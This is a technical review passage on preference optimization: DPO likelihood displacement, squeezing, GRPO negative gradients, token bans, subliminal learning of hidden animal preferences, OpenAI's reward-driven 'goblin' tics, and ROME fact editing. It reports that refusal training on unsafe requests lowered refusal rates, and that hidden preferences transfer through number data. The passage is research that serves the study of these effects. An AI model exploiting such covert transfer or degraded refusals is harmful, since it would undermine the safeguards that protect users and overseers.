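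To test the score, they used it to rank preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, and trained a fresh copy of each model on each of five groups of 512 pairs, from the lowest scores to the highest. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of the preferred answers fell, or the less it rose. Training on the groups with the highest scores caused severe displacement, while training on those with the lowest scores made the preferred answers more likely. When the groups were formed using the two measures that failed, edit distance and the similarity of the last hidden states, the preferred answers nearly always became more likely. The CHES result also held for a second dataset, AlpacaFarm, and for IPO.

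Length may explain part of this success. The hidden states of different answers nearly always have a positive inner product (in more than 99 percent of cases for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so a longer rejected answer adds more positive terms and raises the score. High-scoring pairs did tend to have long rejected answers, but the experiment had no baseline that ranked pairs by length alone. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) concludes only that similar pairs might contribute more to displacement than others.

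CHES also does not predict which answers will become more likely. Razin and colleagues derive a formula for that, but its coefficients can have either sign, and they could not say in general which kinds of answer gain probability. They also prove that training on one prompt can make the preferred answer to another prompt less likely, even when the two examples don't contradict each other. For instance, training "Yes" over "No" on one prompt can make "Sure" less likely on another where "Yes" is already more likely than "No".

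### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Displacement matters more when it raises the probability of dangerous answers. Razin and colleagues took 435 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse such requests, and used 85 percent of them for training. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each generated two answers per request. A judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or compliance, and the researchers always treated refusals as preferred. If both answers were the same type, a reward model chose between them.

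After one pass of DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on the held-out requests. Both models already refused most requests before training, so in more than 70 percent of the pairs the preferred and rejected answers were both refusals, much like "No" and "Never".

Razin and colleagues then trained only on pairs in which both answers were refusals, and refusal rates dropped as they had with the full dataset. This is strong evidence for displacement, because none of these pairs favored a compliant answer. Training on pairs in which both answers complied also lowered refusal rates.

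They tried three remedies:

- **Filtering by CHES.** They kept only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest scores, after adjusting the score for length. Refusal rates rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15 percent worked about as well, but beyond that refusal rates dropped again.
- **Changing the loss.** They added a term that directly rewards a high probability for the preferred answer. This prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did.
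- **Using more distinct pairs.** They used human-labeled answers from other models, always with one refusal and one compliant answer. The preferred answers became more likely and refusal rates did not drop. However, these runs used a learning rate one-fifth as high, which may have helped.

The filter kept only 5 percent of the training set's 370 or so pairs, fewer than 20. Razin and colleagues did not test whether it also helps with general instruction-following, and they note that developers have often used DPO successfully without it.

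### Squeezing, which needs no closeness in meaning

A preferred answer can also lose probability when it has nothing in common with the rejected one. Ren and Sutherland (2024) describe this "squeezing effect" in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. Suppose a training step lowers the log probability of token $y^-$ by changing only the unembeddings. The logit of $y^-$ falls by $\eta(1 - p(y^-))$, and the logit of every other token $t$ rises by $\eta \, p(t)$, so the most likely of these other tokens gets the largest increase.

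In the earlier soup example, the model gave "hot" 72 percent, "cold" 26 percent and "violin" 2 percent. A step with $\eta = 1$ against "violin" changes their logits by about +0.72, +0.26 and −0.98. The probability of "hot" rises to about 81 percent, and that of "cold" falls to 19 percent although no training example mentioned "cold". The same step against "hot" would have raised the probabilities of both other words.

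*A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that when a small training step pushes down token $s$, another token $i$ gains probability exactly when $p_s + p_i$ exceeds the sum of all the squared probabilities. In the soup example, that sum is 0.58. "Violin" and "hot" together have 0.74, so "hot" gains, but "violin" and "cold" have only 0.28, so "cold" loses. Squeezing is therefore worst when the rejected token is already unlikely and one other token dominates. Both conditions are common when the answers in a preference dataset come from people or other models.

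Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. During DPO, the preferred answer, the rejected answer, rephrasings of both and unrelated sentences all became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the log probability of the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred answer. The sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes over the data. In ordinary fine-tuning, the log probability of the preferred answer itself had risen only from −130 to −90.

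Squeezing does not fully explain displacement. When the preferred and rejected tokens follow exactly the same text, pushing one up cancels the squeezing caused by pushing the other down. For example, training "cold" over "violin" after "The soup is too" produces a combined push through the unembeddings that raises "cold", lowers "violin" and leaves the logit of "hot" unchanged. Razin and colleagues could therefore prove that displacement can't occur in this setting if the hidden state is fixed. Ren and Sutherland accept this, but argue that squeezing still dominates when the two tokens follow different texts, as they do once two long answers diverge.

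The single-prompt experiments are the cleanest evidence for the geometric explanation, because squeezing through the unembeddings cancels in them. For longer answers, both causes can operate at once, and Ren and Sutherland's results show signs of both. Rephrasings of the preferred answer fell more slowly than rephrasings of the rejected one, although the model had trained on neither, so similarity to the training answers also mattered.

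### Later evidence and repairs for DPO

*DPO-Shift* (2025) confirms that the average log probability of preferred answers also falls on test prompts the model never trained on. *ACPO* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that take images as well as text, where the probability of preferred answers rose briefly and then fell steadily. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces a significant part of the fall to a small number of tokens whose probabilities drop sharply, so an average over a whole answer can hide which tokens account for it.

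Several methods aim to reduce squeezing. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned a model on both the preferred and rejected answers before starting DPO, to make the rejected answers more likely. This made the model slightly worse at first, and its answers beat an ordinary model's in 47 percent of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. After four passes of DPO on both models, its answers won 69 percent of the time with ChatGPT as judge and 60 percent with Claude 3. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) more directly weakens the downward push on rejected answers that are already very unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) likewise attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model has already learned to avoid but that still produce large gradients.

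Other methods change how the loss measures closeness to the reference model. Let $r$ be an answer's new probability divided by its original one. The penalty behind standard DPO is based on $r \ln r$, which is smallest when $r$ is about 0.37, so it does not discourage moderate falls in probability. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proves that, to resist displacement, the penalty must not reach its minimum below $r = 1$. A loss designed to meet this condition reduced displacement in experiments and performed about as well as DPO on standard benchmarks. The paper does not prove that the condition is sufficient, and its main experiments used only one model and one dataset.

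### Negative gradients in reinforcement learning

Any method that lowers the probability of bad answers could have these problems. Ren extends the squeezing analysis to unlearning and to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that developers often use to improve mathematical reasoning. In GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and training raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest.

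Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured the effect in models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. For each math question, they started from the original weights, made one GRPO update on eight sampled answers, and measured the change in the log probability of the correct ones. It barely rose on some questions and fell on others. When they removed the part of the update that lowers the probability of incorrect answers, the correct answers gained several times as much on many of those questions.

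The questions with the smallest gains tended to have wrong answers that were nearly right, or that reached the correct result in the wrong format. Deng and colleagues explain this by deriving a score much like CHES, which shows that penalizing a wrong answer also penalizes the correct steps it shares with a right one. GRPO uses answers that the model has just generated, which are less likely to be the improbable kind that causes the worst squeezing. Displacement still occurs, which suggests that similarity has a separate effect, although a sampled answer can contain unlikely tokens.

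*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) combines both factors in one formula for models that use search tools to answer questions. The harm to correct answers grows when the wrong answers are unlikely and when their hidden states resemble those of the correct answers.

Squeezing causes another problem in reinforcement learning, where a model has to try different approaches to discover which ones work. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) and *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) both show that pushing a token down raises the logit of each alternative in proportion to its current probability. Repeated corrections can therefore strengthen the model's most likely approach while less common but valid ones disappear.

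Removing the downward pushes altogether can make a model worse. Deng and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only on its correct answers scored 1.3 percent lower on average than one trained with ordinary GRPO. They had more success weakening the penalty only on the tokens in a wrong answer that do most to lower the probability of correct answers. This improved results on math benchmarks for models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Selecting tokens by low probability alone can destabilize training. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* reports that restricting downward pushes on unlikely tokens made the model's predictions increasingly spread out, until training collapsed.

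## Promoting or suppressing a single word

A developer may want a model to use "delve" less often, or "owl" more often, without changing how it uses other words. How close the developer can get depends on whether the edit changes the model's hidden states, the word's unembedding, or its logit directly.

### Why a hidden state cannot move one logit alone

A model with 50,000 tokens and 4,096-dimensional hidden states computes 50,000 logits from 4,096 numbers. If the last hidden state shifts by $\delta$, the logit of every token $t$ changes by $\delta \cdot w_t$, where $w_t$ is the token's unembedding. To raise the logit of "owl" without changing any others, $\delta$ would have to be perpendicular to all the other unembeddings. Because there are so many more tokens than dimensions, those unembeddings normally span the whole space, and only a zero shift is perpendicular to all of them. Researchers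 call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

The toy model from earlier, which has three tokens in two dimensions, has the same problem. Any shift that raises the logit of "hot" also changes the logit of "cold", "violin" or both. The unembeddings are (2, 1) for "hot", (2, −1) for "cold" and (−1, 0) for "violin". The shortest shift that raises the logit of "hot" by 1 is (0.4, 0.2), which also raises "cold" by 0.6 and lowers "violin" by 0.4. The shift (0.25, 0.5) gives the same increase for "hot" without changing "cold", but it lowers "violin" by 0.25. The shift (0, 1) also raises "hot" by 1 and doesn't change "violin", but it lowers "cold" by 1.

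The limit guarantees some side effects, but they can be small. If all unembeddings have the same length, the shortest shift that raises one logit by 1 changes every other logit by the cosine between its unembedding and the target's. The cosines forced by crowding are tiny, but the logits of words such as "owls" and "eagle" will move much more, because their unembeddings lie closer to that of "owl".

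Changing the unembedding vector of "owl" avoids the limit, because no other token's logit depends on that vector. But if the model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, the change also affects how the model processes "owl" in a prompt.

### Adding a bias to one logit

A logit bias is a number that software adds to a token's logit each time the model generates a token. It changes no weights and no other logits. If the token had probability $p$ and the bias is $b$, the new probabilities are

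$$p' = \frac{p\,e^b}{1 - p + p\,e^b}, \qquad p'_j = \frac{p_j}{1 - p + p\,e^b} \ \text{ for every other token } j$$

The probabilities of all the other tokens rise or fall by the same factor, so the most likely of them changes by the most percentage points. In the soup example, a ban on "hot" raises "cold" from 26 to 92 percent and "violin" from 2 to 8 percent. If "scalding" had been the second most likely word, a synonym would have replaced "hot" instead. A developer who bans "delve" can therefore expect "explore" or "examine" in many of the same places, which may be what they want.

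A more serious problem is that a bias applies to single tokens, and many words consist of several. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) give the example of "catatonic" in *Antislop*. If the model splits it into "cat" and "atonic", banning the first token also bans every other word that starts with that token. They tested such bans on Gemma 3 12B, targeting words and phrases that the model overuses in fiction, such as the name "Elara", which appeared about 85,000 times as often as in human writing. Banning a list of 8,000 patterns with a bias of −100 lowered the model's writing quality from 68 to 28 out of 100, as scored by another model.

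Their alternative waits until a whole pattern has appeared, returns to its first token, lowers that token's probability at that position only, and generates again from there. This removed every listed pattern without reducing quality, but it cut generation speed by 69 to 96 percent, depending on the length of the list. A weaker setting allows a banned word when the model has no good alternative, so the model can still write an essay about tapestries when a user asks for one.

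### Token entanglement

Some reported side effects involve words with no obvious connection. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a "teacher" model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls.

Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025), in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, proposed that the softmax bottleneck causes a student model to pick up its teacher's preference. On their account, some pairs of tokens, such as "owl" and "087", share directions in the unembedding, so raising the probability of one raises that of the other. They call such tokens entangled. A teacher that favors "owl" would then produce "087" slightly more often, and a student that learns to produce "087" more often would come to favor "owl".

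To find entangled pairs, the researchers told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that it loved a certain animal, asked for its favorite animal, and looked for the number with the highest probability as the answer. In the reverse test, telling the model that it loved the number 23 raised the probability of "cat" as its favorite animal from 1 to 90 percent. Prompts of this kind worked for 12 of 18 animals, while training on number sequences had worked for 7. For most animals, the entangled numbers also appeared more often in that animal's training data than in the data for other animals.

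In a further test with GPT-4.1 nano, Zur and colleagues left out any number token that the teacher gave a probability below 5 percent. The student's success rate for "owl" fell from 60 to about 28 percent. They conclude that improbable tokens explain only part of the transfer.

These results show that numbers and animals are linked in the model's behavior. They are weaker evidence that the unembeddings cause this link, because the output probabilities used to find the pairs depend on every layer. Telling a model that it loves 23 also differs from raising the probability of "23", because the prompt can affect the answer through all the model's layers.

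In *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, Velmurugan (2026) measured the unembeddings of 18 animals and 1,110 number tokens directly. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine similarity between an animal's unembedding and a number's had an average correlation of 0.188 with how strongly a prompt about the number favored the animal. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the correlation was only 0.108. Fixed geometry thus predicted little of the behavior in either model.

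To find which layers determine the answer, Velmurugan ran prompts about two different numbers and copied the hidden state at the answer position from one run into the other. When copied halfway through the layers, the state had almost no effect on the final animal scores in the 8B model (0.038, where 1 would mean that the scores followed it fully). In the 70B model the effect was 0.773, so the first half of the layers had already mostly converted the number into an animal preference.

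The way a model splits numbers into tokens can also create a false association. Two small Qwen3 models split "087" into several tokens. When Velmurugan scored whole three-digit numbers, the correlation between the two directions (animal to number and number to animal) was about −0.05 in both models. Averaging the score per token and pooling numbers of different lengths produced correlations of 0.10 and 0.23, but these disappeared after a correction for length.

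Experiments with training are also evidence against an explanation based on fixed geometry. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. The addition's rank limits how many independent directions it can use. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and preferences for eagles, owls and wolves at rank 64. Higher ranks weakened the effect, and training all the weights removed it.

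The system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, mattered even more. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a wolf-loving model, under a prompt that called the Qwen model ChatGPT. When asked about its favorite animal, the trained model mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of answers under the same prompt, but in only 0.9 percent under Qwen's default prompt. The unembeddings are identical in both cases, so they cannot explain the difference. In models trained with the default prompt, switching on the LoRA weights only at the "Qwen" tokens restored most of the effect for cats and eagles.

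LoRA may not be essential, though. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, trained only the student's embedding matrix and produced transfer even in models that had shown none with the usual method. They also recovered the teacher's preference from some datasets that had failed to change the student, which suggests that the training, not the data, caused those failures. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* attributes the transfer to a few positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different tokens, and concludes that the effect does not need global token entanglement.

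### When related words carry the change

Unembedding geometry has much clearer effects among related words. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) trained a teacher model to favor the word "seven", then trained a student model to match the teacher's probabilities for every token except "seven". The student's probability of saying "seven" on new prompts still rose from almost nothing to about 0.5.

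The teacher had also become more likely to output "eight", "nine" and "six". Training the student to match those probabilities shifted its hidden states toward the unembeddings of those words, which are close to the unembedding of "seven". The effect was just as strong when Madl froze the unembeddings and trained only the other weights.

Two interventions support this explanation. In the first, Madl removed the part of the unembedding of "seven" that it shared with its nearest neighbors, and the probability of "seven" fell below 0.001. Removing a random part of the same dimension had no effect. In the second, Madl left the neighbors out of the training as well. Excluding the nearest 5, 20 and 100 reduced the probability of "seven" from 0.49 to 0.33, 0.21 and 0.03, while excluding equally common random tokens had no effect.

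Most of these experiments used random tokens as input text, which exaggerates the effect. With natural text, the probability of "seven" rose by 0.15. The effect was even smaller in a test closer to the owl experiment. In that test, the student learned a favorite digit from number sequences, and the digit's probability reached only 0.017, about 110 times its starting value. Madl does not claim that unembeddings are the main route in that case.

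*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) describes a similar test with a preference for bears in Pythia-160M. Excluding 43 tokens for animal names from training greatly reduced the transfer, but some remained. Both results mean that keeping a word out of the training signal is not enough to prevent it from becoming more common if related words stay in.

Related words also rise together after ordinary fine-tuning. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compared models' logits before and after fine-tuning, using web text unrelated to the training topic. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes and comments in Python code. The tokens it favored after fine-tuning included "Cake", "culinary" and "Bakery", as well as the Chinese words for baking and cooking. If the training documents were in English, the Chinese words are better evidence of spread, because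 the English words may have appeared in those documents.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a few words spread through widely used models as verbal tics. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines these as recurring expressions with little connection to what the text needs at that point. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and that of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The words became even more common with GPT-5.4.

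OpenAI traced the habit to "Nerdy", an optional personality that told the model to be playful. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in its other responses. During reinforcement learning, a reward meant to encourage the personality had favored metaphors about creatures. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problems without those words.

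The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as mentions of goblins and gremlins increased under that prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. Raising a rare word's logit by a fixed amount in every context would produce this pattern, because it multiplies a small probability by nearly the same factor everywhere. Tomihari's analysis predicts that training through the unembedding would raise a word's logit in this way. But OpenAI reported no measurements of embeddings or hidden states, and a general shift toward a playful style could have produced the same pattern.

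OpenAI also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tic words, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The simpler explanation is that the reward favored creature metaphors in general, so it may have encouraged each of these words directly rather than through spread from "goblin" to its neighbors in the embedding space.

Reusing model outputs as training data is another possible cause. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data for fine-tuning GPT-5.5. If a model writes about goblins and its answers become training examples, the next model learns the habit by imitation, which doesn't require similar vectors. This could help explain why GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality. It less convincingly explains the parallel increases with and without the prompt during reinforcement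 learning.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to the prompt for Codex, its coding agent.

### Training a model to avoid a word

Paech and colleagues also trained models to avoid overused patterns. Each training example stopped just before a pattern and listed the pattern's first token as rejected and several alternatives as chosen. With 8,000 patterns, DPO removed 81 percent of their occurrences but lowered the writing quality score from 68 to 55 and lexical diversity by 26 percent. Their own method stops increasing the chosen tokens' lead over the rejected token once it reaches a set margin, and it penalizes changes in the logits. It removed 83 percent of occurrences, with almost no loss of quality and 5 percent less diversity.

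They then weakened these safeguards one at a time and recorded the average change in logits:

| Training | Rejected token | Chosen tokens | All other tokens | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All safeguards | −3.93 | +1.23 | −0.26 | 68 |
| No penalty on chosen and rejected tokens | −8.31 | −2.91 | −3.17 | 40 |
| Margin effectively removed | −7.02 | +1.48 | −0.35 | 20 |

Without the penalty on chosen and rejected tokens, the logits of the whole vocabulary fell along with that of the rejected token. Much of that fall is harmless in itself, because subtracting the same amount from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Quality was lowest in the last row, where the other logits had barely changed on average. That average can hide large changes in a few important tokens, and suppressing a word too strongly can also damage text that needs it.

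### Removing a word but keeping its meaning

When a developer wants to remove a word but keep the idea behind it, the edit succeeds if the model uses a synonym instead. *IWIBench* (von Csefalvay, Doma and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of edit, which it calls lexical inhibition. One AI model edits the weights of a smaller one, Gemma 3 4B, without gradients. If the banned word is "dog", the edited model should call a barking pet a "canine" and still classify it as a mammal. The score multiplies the edited model's improvement on the target questions by the share of control questions it still answers correctly.

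OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.50 at low reasoning, 0.99 at medium and 0.67 at high. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.83, and three open-weight models scored zero. These differences mean little, because the test had only six target questions, one of which Gemma already answered correctly, and each editor attempted each task once.

In one recorded series of attempts, Astra had to stop Gemma from using "doctor" and "teacher". When asked for a common term for "physician", Gemma first answered "Doc", then "Phys" after another edit, and finally "physician". For "educator", it went from "Teach" to "Instructor". Each time Astra suppressed a token, a fragment or variant replaced it, and Astra had to redirect that one too. After the final edit, Gemma passed both test questions and still answered all 66 controls correctly, although "physician" only repeats the word in the question.

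In every task, all of Astra's final edits changed the matrix that Gemma uses for both embedding and unembedding. The controls therefore matter here, because they include questions that test whether the model still understands the banned words.

### Banned words in the game of Taboo

In the game of Taboo, a player describes a target word without using certain closely related words, and others try to guess it. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had language models play with 194 Italian cards. Gemma 3 4B followed the rules on 34.0 percent of cards when the prompt didn't list the forbidden words, and on 91.2 percent when it did.

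Blocking related tokens throughout generation raised this to 98.5 percent, but it banned an average of 469 tokens per card. It banned 2,171 tokens for one card because the card listed the phrase "per la miseria", which contains the Italian words for "for" and "the". A method that checked each complete word and went back only when necessary reached 96.4 percent without banning any tokens in advance.

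The token ban sometimes made a model more likely to say another word it was not supposed to say. With reasoning switched off, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used the target word in 12.9 percent of unrestricted descriptions and 17.5 percent of descriptions written under the ban. The ban did not cover the target word, which is often the closest word left once related words are blocked.

Candussio and colleagues also tried to suppress the meaning of the forbidden words. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks hidden states down into features, to find the feature most active for each forbidden word. They then pushed Gemma's hidden states away from those features during generation. Gemma followed the rules on only 55.7 percent of cards and still used a forbidden word outright on 31.4 percent.

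This steering also disrupted the model's Italian. In the sample that human players tried to guess, 45 percent of the steered descriptions switched into another language, compared with 6 percent of those written under token restrictions. The switching may explain part of steering's apparent success at avoiding forbidden words, since a description in English is unlikely to contain a forbidden Italian word. People guessed the target from 31 percent of the steered descriptions, 38 percent of those written under token restrictions and 23 percent of those written under a prompt alone. The token restrictions thus left enough meaning for people to guess from. Steering often failed to remove the forbidden words.

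Prompts that forbid a word can also leave its meaning active. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to write about settings related to 17 concepts, with and without an instruction not to mention the concept. One prompt asked for a description of an arctic environment without a mention of a white bear. The instruction reduced the share of answers that named the concept from 10 percent to zero, but a linear probe could still detect the concept in the hidden states. Answers written with the instruction were also slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than answers written without it, by 0.012 on a similarity scale. For example, when told not to mention self-harm, models often wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care.

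That difference is small, and an instruction to mention the concept had much stronger effects. The instruction not to mention it also puts the concept in the prompt, so some trace in the hidden states is expected. Banning the word with a logit bias would not introduce the concept, but it would not remove it from the hidden states either, because the bias acts only after the model has computed them.

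## How an edited fact affects other facts

The formula that ROME uses to edit a weight matrix also gives the exact change in that matrix's output for any other input. Predicting the model's answers is harder, because the answers also depend on how later layers process the changed output.

### The feed-forward layer as a memory

The feed-forward part of a layer has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the hidden state into a longer vector. The second, $W$, turns that vector into the output that the layer adds to the hidden state. Researchers who treat the layer as a memory call $W$'s input the key and its output the value. When the model reads "Eiffel Tower", the key identifies the tower, and the value carries what the layer stores about it.

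This memory holds far more key-value pairs than a key has dimensions, so it can't look up one entry in isolation. *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the value the memory returns for any key is a weighted sum of the stored values.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the layers that recall facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They ran prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved all the hidden states. They then added noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Finally, they repeated the noisy run, each time restoring a single hidden state to its saved value. Restoring the layer 15 state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. At the same token,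 restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only up to 1.6. They concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model processes the subject's last token.

### How ROME inserts a fact

To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, ROME takes three steps at one middle layer:

1. It finds the tower's key, $k_*$. It runs the model on about 50 short random texts that each end in "Eiffel Tower", and averages the keys at the last token.
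2. It finds a new value, $v_*$. It searches for a vector that, as the layer's output at that token, makes the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome". A second term in the search keeps the model's predictions after "Eiffel Tower is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still treats it as a tower. No weights change during this step.
3. It changes $W$ so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$, while keeping the total squared error on the other stored pairs as small as possible.

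The third step has an exact solution:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1} k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

Here $C$ is the second-moment matrix of the keys, which records how large keys tend to be along each direction. Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. MEMIT, a later method from the same group, inserts many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers.

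### How much of the change reaches another key

Multiplying the new matrix by some other key $k$ shows how much the output for that key has changed:

$$\hat W k - W k = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}\,(v_* - W k_*)$$

The last factor is the change that ROME inserted for the edited subject. The fraction in front of it is how much of that change also applies to $k$. This fraction is 1 for the edited key and can be zero or negative for other keys.

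Suppose the edited key is (0.8, 0.6) and another subject's key is (1, 0). If $C$ is the identity matrix, the fraction is 0.8/1, so 80 percent of the change also applies to the other subject. If keys are typically larger along the first axis, and $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, the numerator becomes 0.8/4 = 0.2 and the denominator becomes 0.64/4 + 0.36 = 0.52, so only about 38 percent of the change applies to the other subject.

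The same $C$ that protects one subject can increase the leak to another. For a third subject with the key (0, 1), it raises the leak from 60 percent to 115 percent. ROME minimizes the total disturbance over all the stored keys, so it shifts the change toward directions that few keys use, and a subject whose key lies along one of those directions can receive more of the change. Leaks can also be asymmetric. With this $C$, an edit to the subject at (1, 0) would pass 80 percent of its change to the one at (0.8, 0.6).

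### Keys that interfere

In *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024), Hu, Cao and colleagues calculated the leak fraction for pairs drawn from 128 facts in 11 models, from GPT-2 Small to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Most fractions were close to zero, but every layer of every model had some pairs with clear overlap. Within a model family, the fractions clustered more tightly around zero in larger models.

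In the first layer of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the fraction was 1.00 for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky. Hu and colleagues conclude that editing this layer to make French Mayakovsky's native language would also make it Bukovsky's. They attribute such overlaps to related knowledge, but their list suggests that spelling matters more. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also scored 1.00, and "Final Fantasy X" overlapped slightly with "Honda CBX", a motorcycle. The first feed-forward part of GPT-J works on a token's embedding before attention has added anything from earlier words, so any two names that end in the same token have identical keys there. ROME normally edits middle layers, where the hidden state reflects the whole name, so these pairs provide little evidence about ordinary edits.

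Small leaks can add up over many edits. When Hu and colleagues edited GPT-J repeatedly with ROME, the model's confidence in unrelated facts gradually fell, and it eventually stopped recalling them. They describe the interference as growing in proportion to the number of edits, which would be true if the leaks all pushed in the same direction. But the leaked fractions average about zero, so some should cancel. For example, suppose 1,000 edits of equal size each leak 2 percent to an unrelated fact. The leaks add up to 20 times the change from one edit if they all align, but typically to only about 0.6 times that change if their directions are random.

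An ideal memory would give every name for a subject nearly the same key and give other subjects very different keys. Yan and colleagues found that Llama 2 does neither reliably. They measured the similarity that appears in the leak formula, scaled so that the original key scores 1. Rephrasing the subject's name generally lowered the score below 0.4, and adding a long unrelated passage before the prompt lowered it to between 0.2 and 0.9. The keys for two different basketball players, Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant, overlapped. An edit that places Slovenia in Antarctica can therefore fail when a user writes "Republic of Slovenia", and an edit about Jordan may affect answers about Bryant.

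The matrix $C$ may cause some of the trouble with rephrasing. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) compared the keys that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced when the same fact appeared as a statement, a question and an instruction. The keys had cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.92 before any adjustment by $C$, but $C^{-1}$ magnifies differences along rarely used directions. After they edited several facts about one subject together, rewording the prompt moved the edited layer's output by an average of 26.1, more than the 23.3 it could move without losing the new answers. Replacing $C$ with the identity matrix reduced the movement to 17.4.

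Liu and colleagues argue that editors can drop $C$ safely because keys for different subjects had an average cosine similarity of only 0.04. Even with an average that low, a few pairs can still have large overlaps, like those that Hu and colleagues found.

### The edited subject and its neighbors

Hidden states depend only on the text so far, so the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Eiffel Tower has a height of" produce the same key at the end of the name. Both prompts therefore receive nearly all of the inserted change.

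The height may not change, because later layers may not use the altered part of the value when the model answers a question about height. Liu and colleagues compared the gradients for different facts about one subject and found average cosines of only 0.04 to 0.08, so a small change that made the answer about one fact more likely would have little effect on the answer about another. But ROME often has to replace a confident answer, which can take a large change, and this first-order prediction may fail for large changes.

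Facts about other subjects should be safer, since less of the change reaches their keys. To test this, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of false facts to insert, each with prompts about similar subjects that should keep their old answers. The score is the share of these prompts for which the old answer remains more probable than the new one:

| Model | Before editing | After ROME | After fine-tuning one layer |
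|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 78.1% | 75.4% | 40.4% |
| GPT-J | 83.0% | 78.9% | 10.3% |

One example edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. Two editing methods other than ROME also caused the model to place the physicist Robert Millikan in medicine. After the ROME edit, the model still placed Millikan in astronomy, the same wrong answer it had given before the edit.

A pass-or-fail comparison can miss substantial damage. If an edit lowered the probability of "Paris" as the location of the Louvre from 90 to 30 percent and raised the probability of "Rome" from 1 to 20 percent, the model would still pass because "Paris" would remain more likely than "Rome". *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) criticizes existing tests of specificity and proposes a continuous measure of how much the model's behavior changes.

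### Logical consequences that edits miss

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests whether editing one fact changes related facts when it should. Its edits cover 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random facts and 1,000 facts about popular subjects.

One edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then change its answers to four types of question. It should name Prince as Carminowe's sibling, give Carminowe's profession when asked about the profession of Prince's sibling, include Carminowe when asked for the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince), and do the same when asked about Prince by his full name, Prince Roger Nelson. It should still name Prince's existing siblings, and its answers about other facts, such as who his mother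 is, should stay the same.

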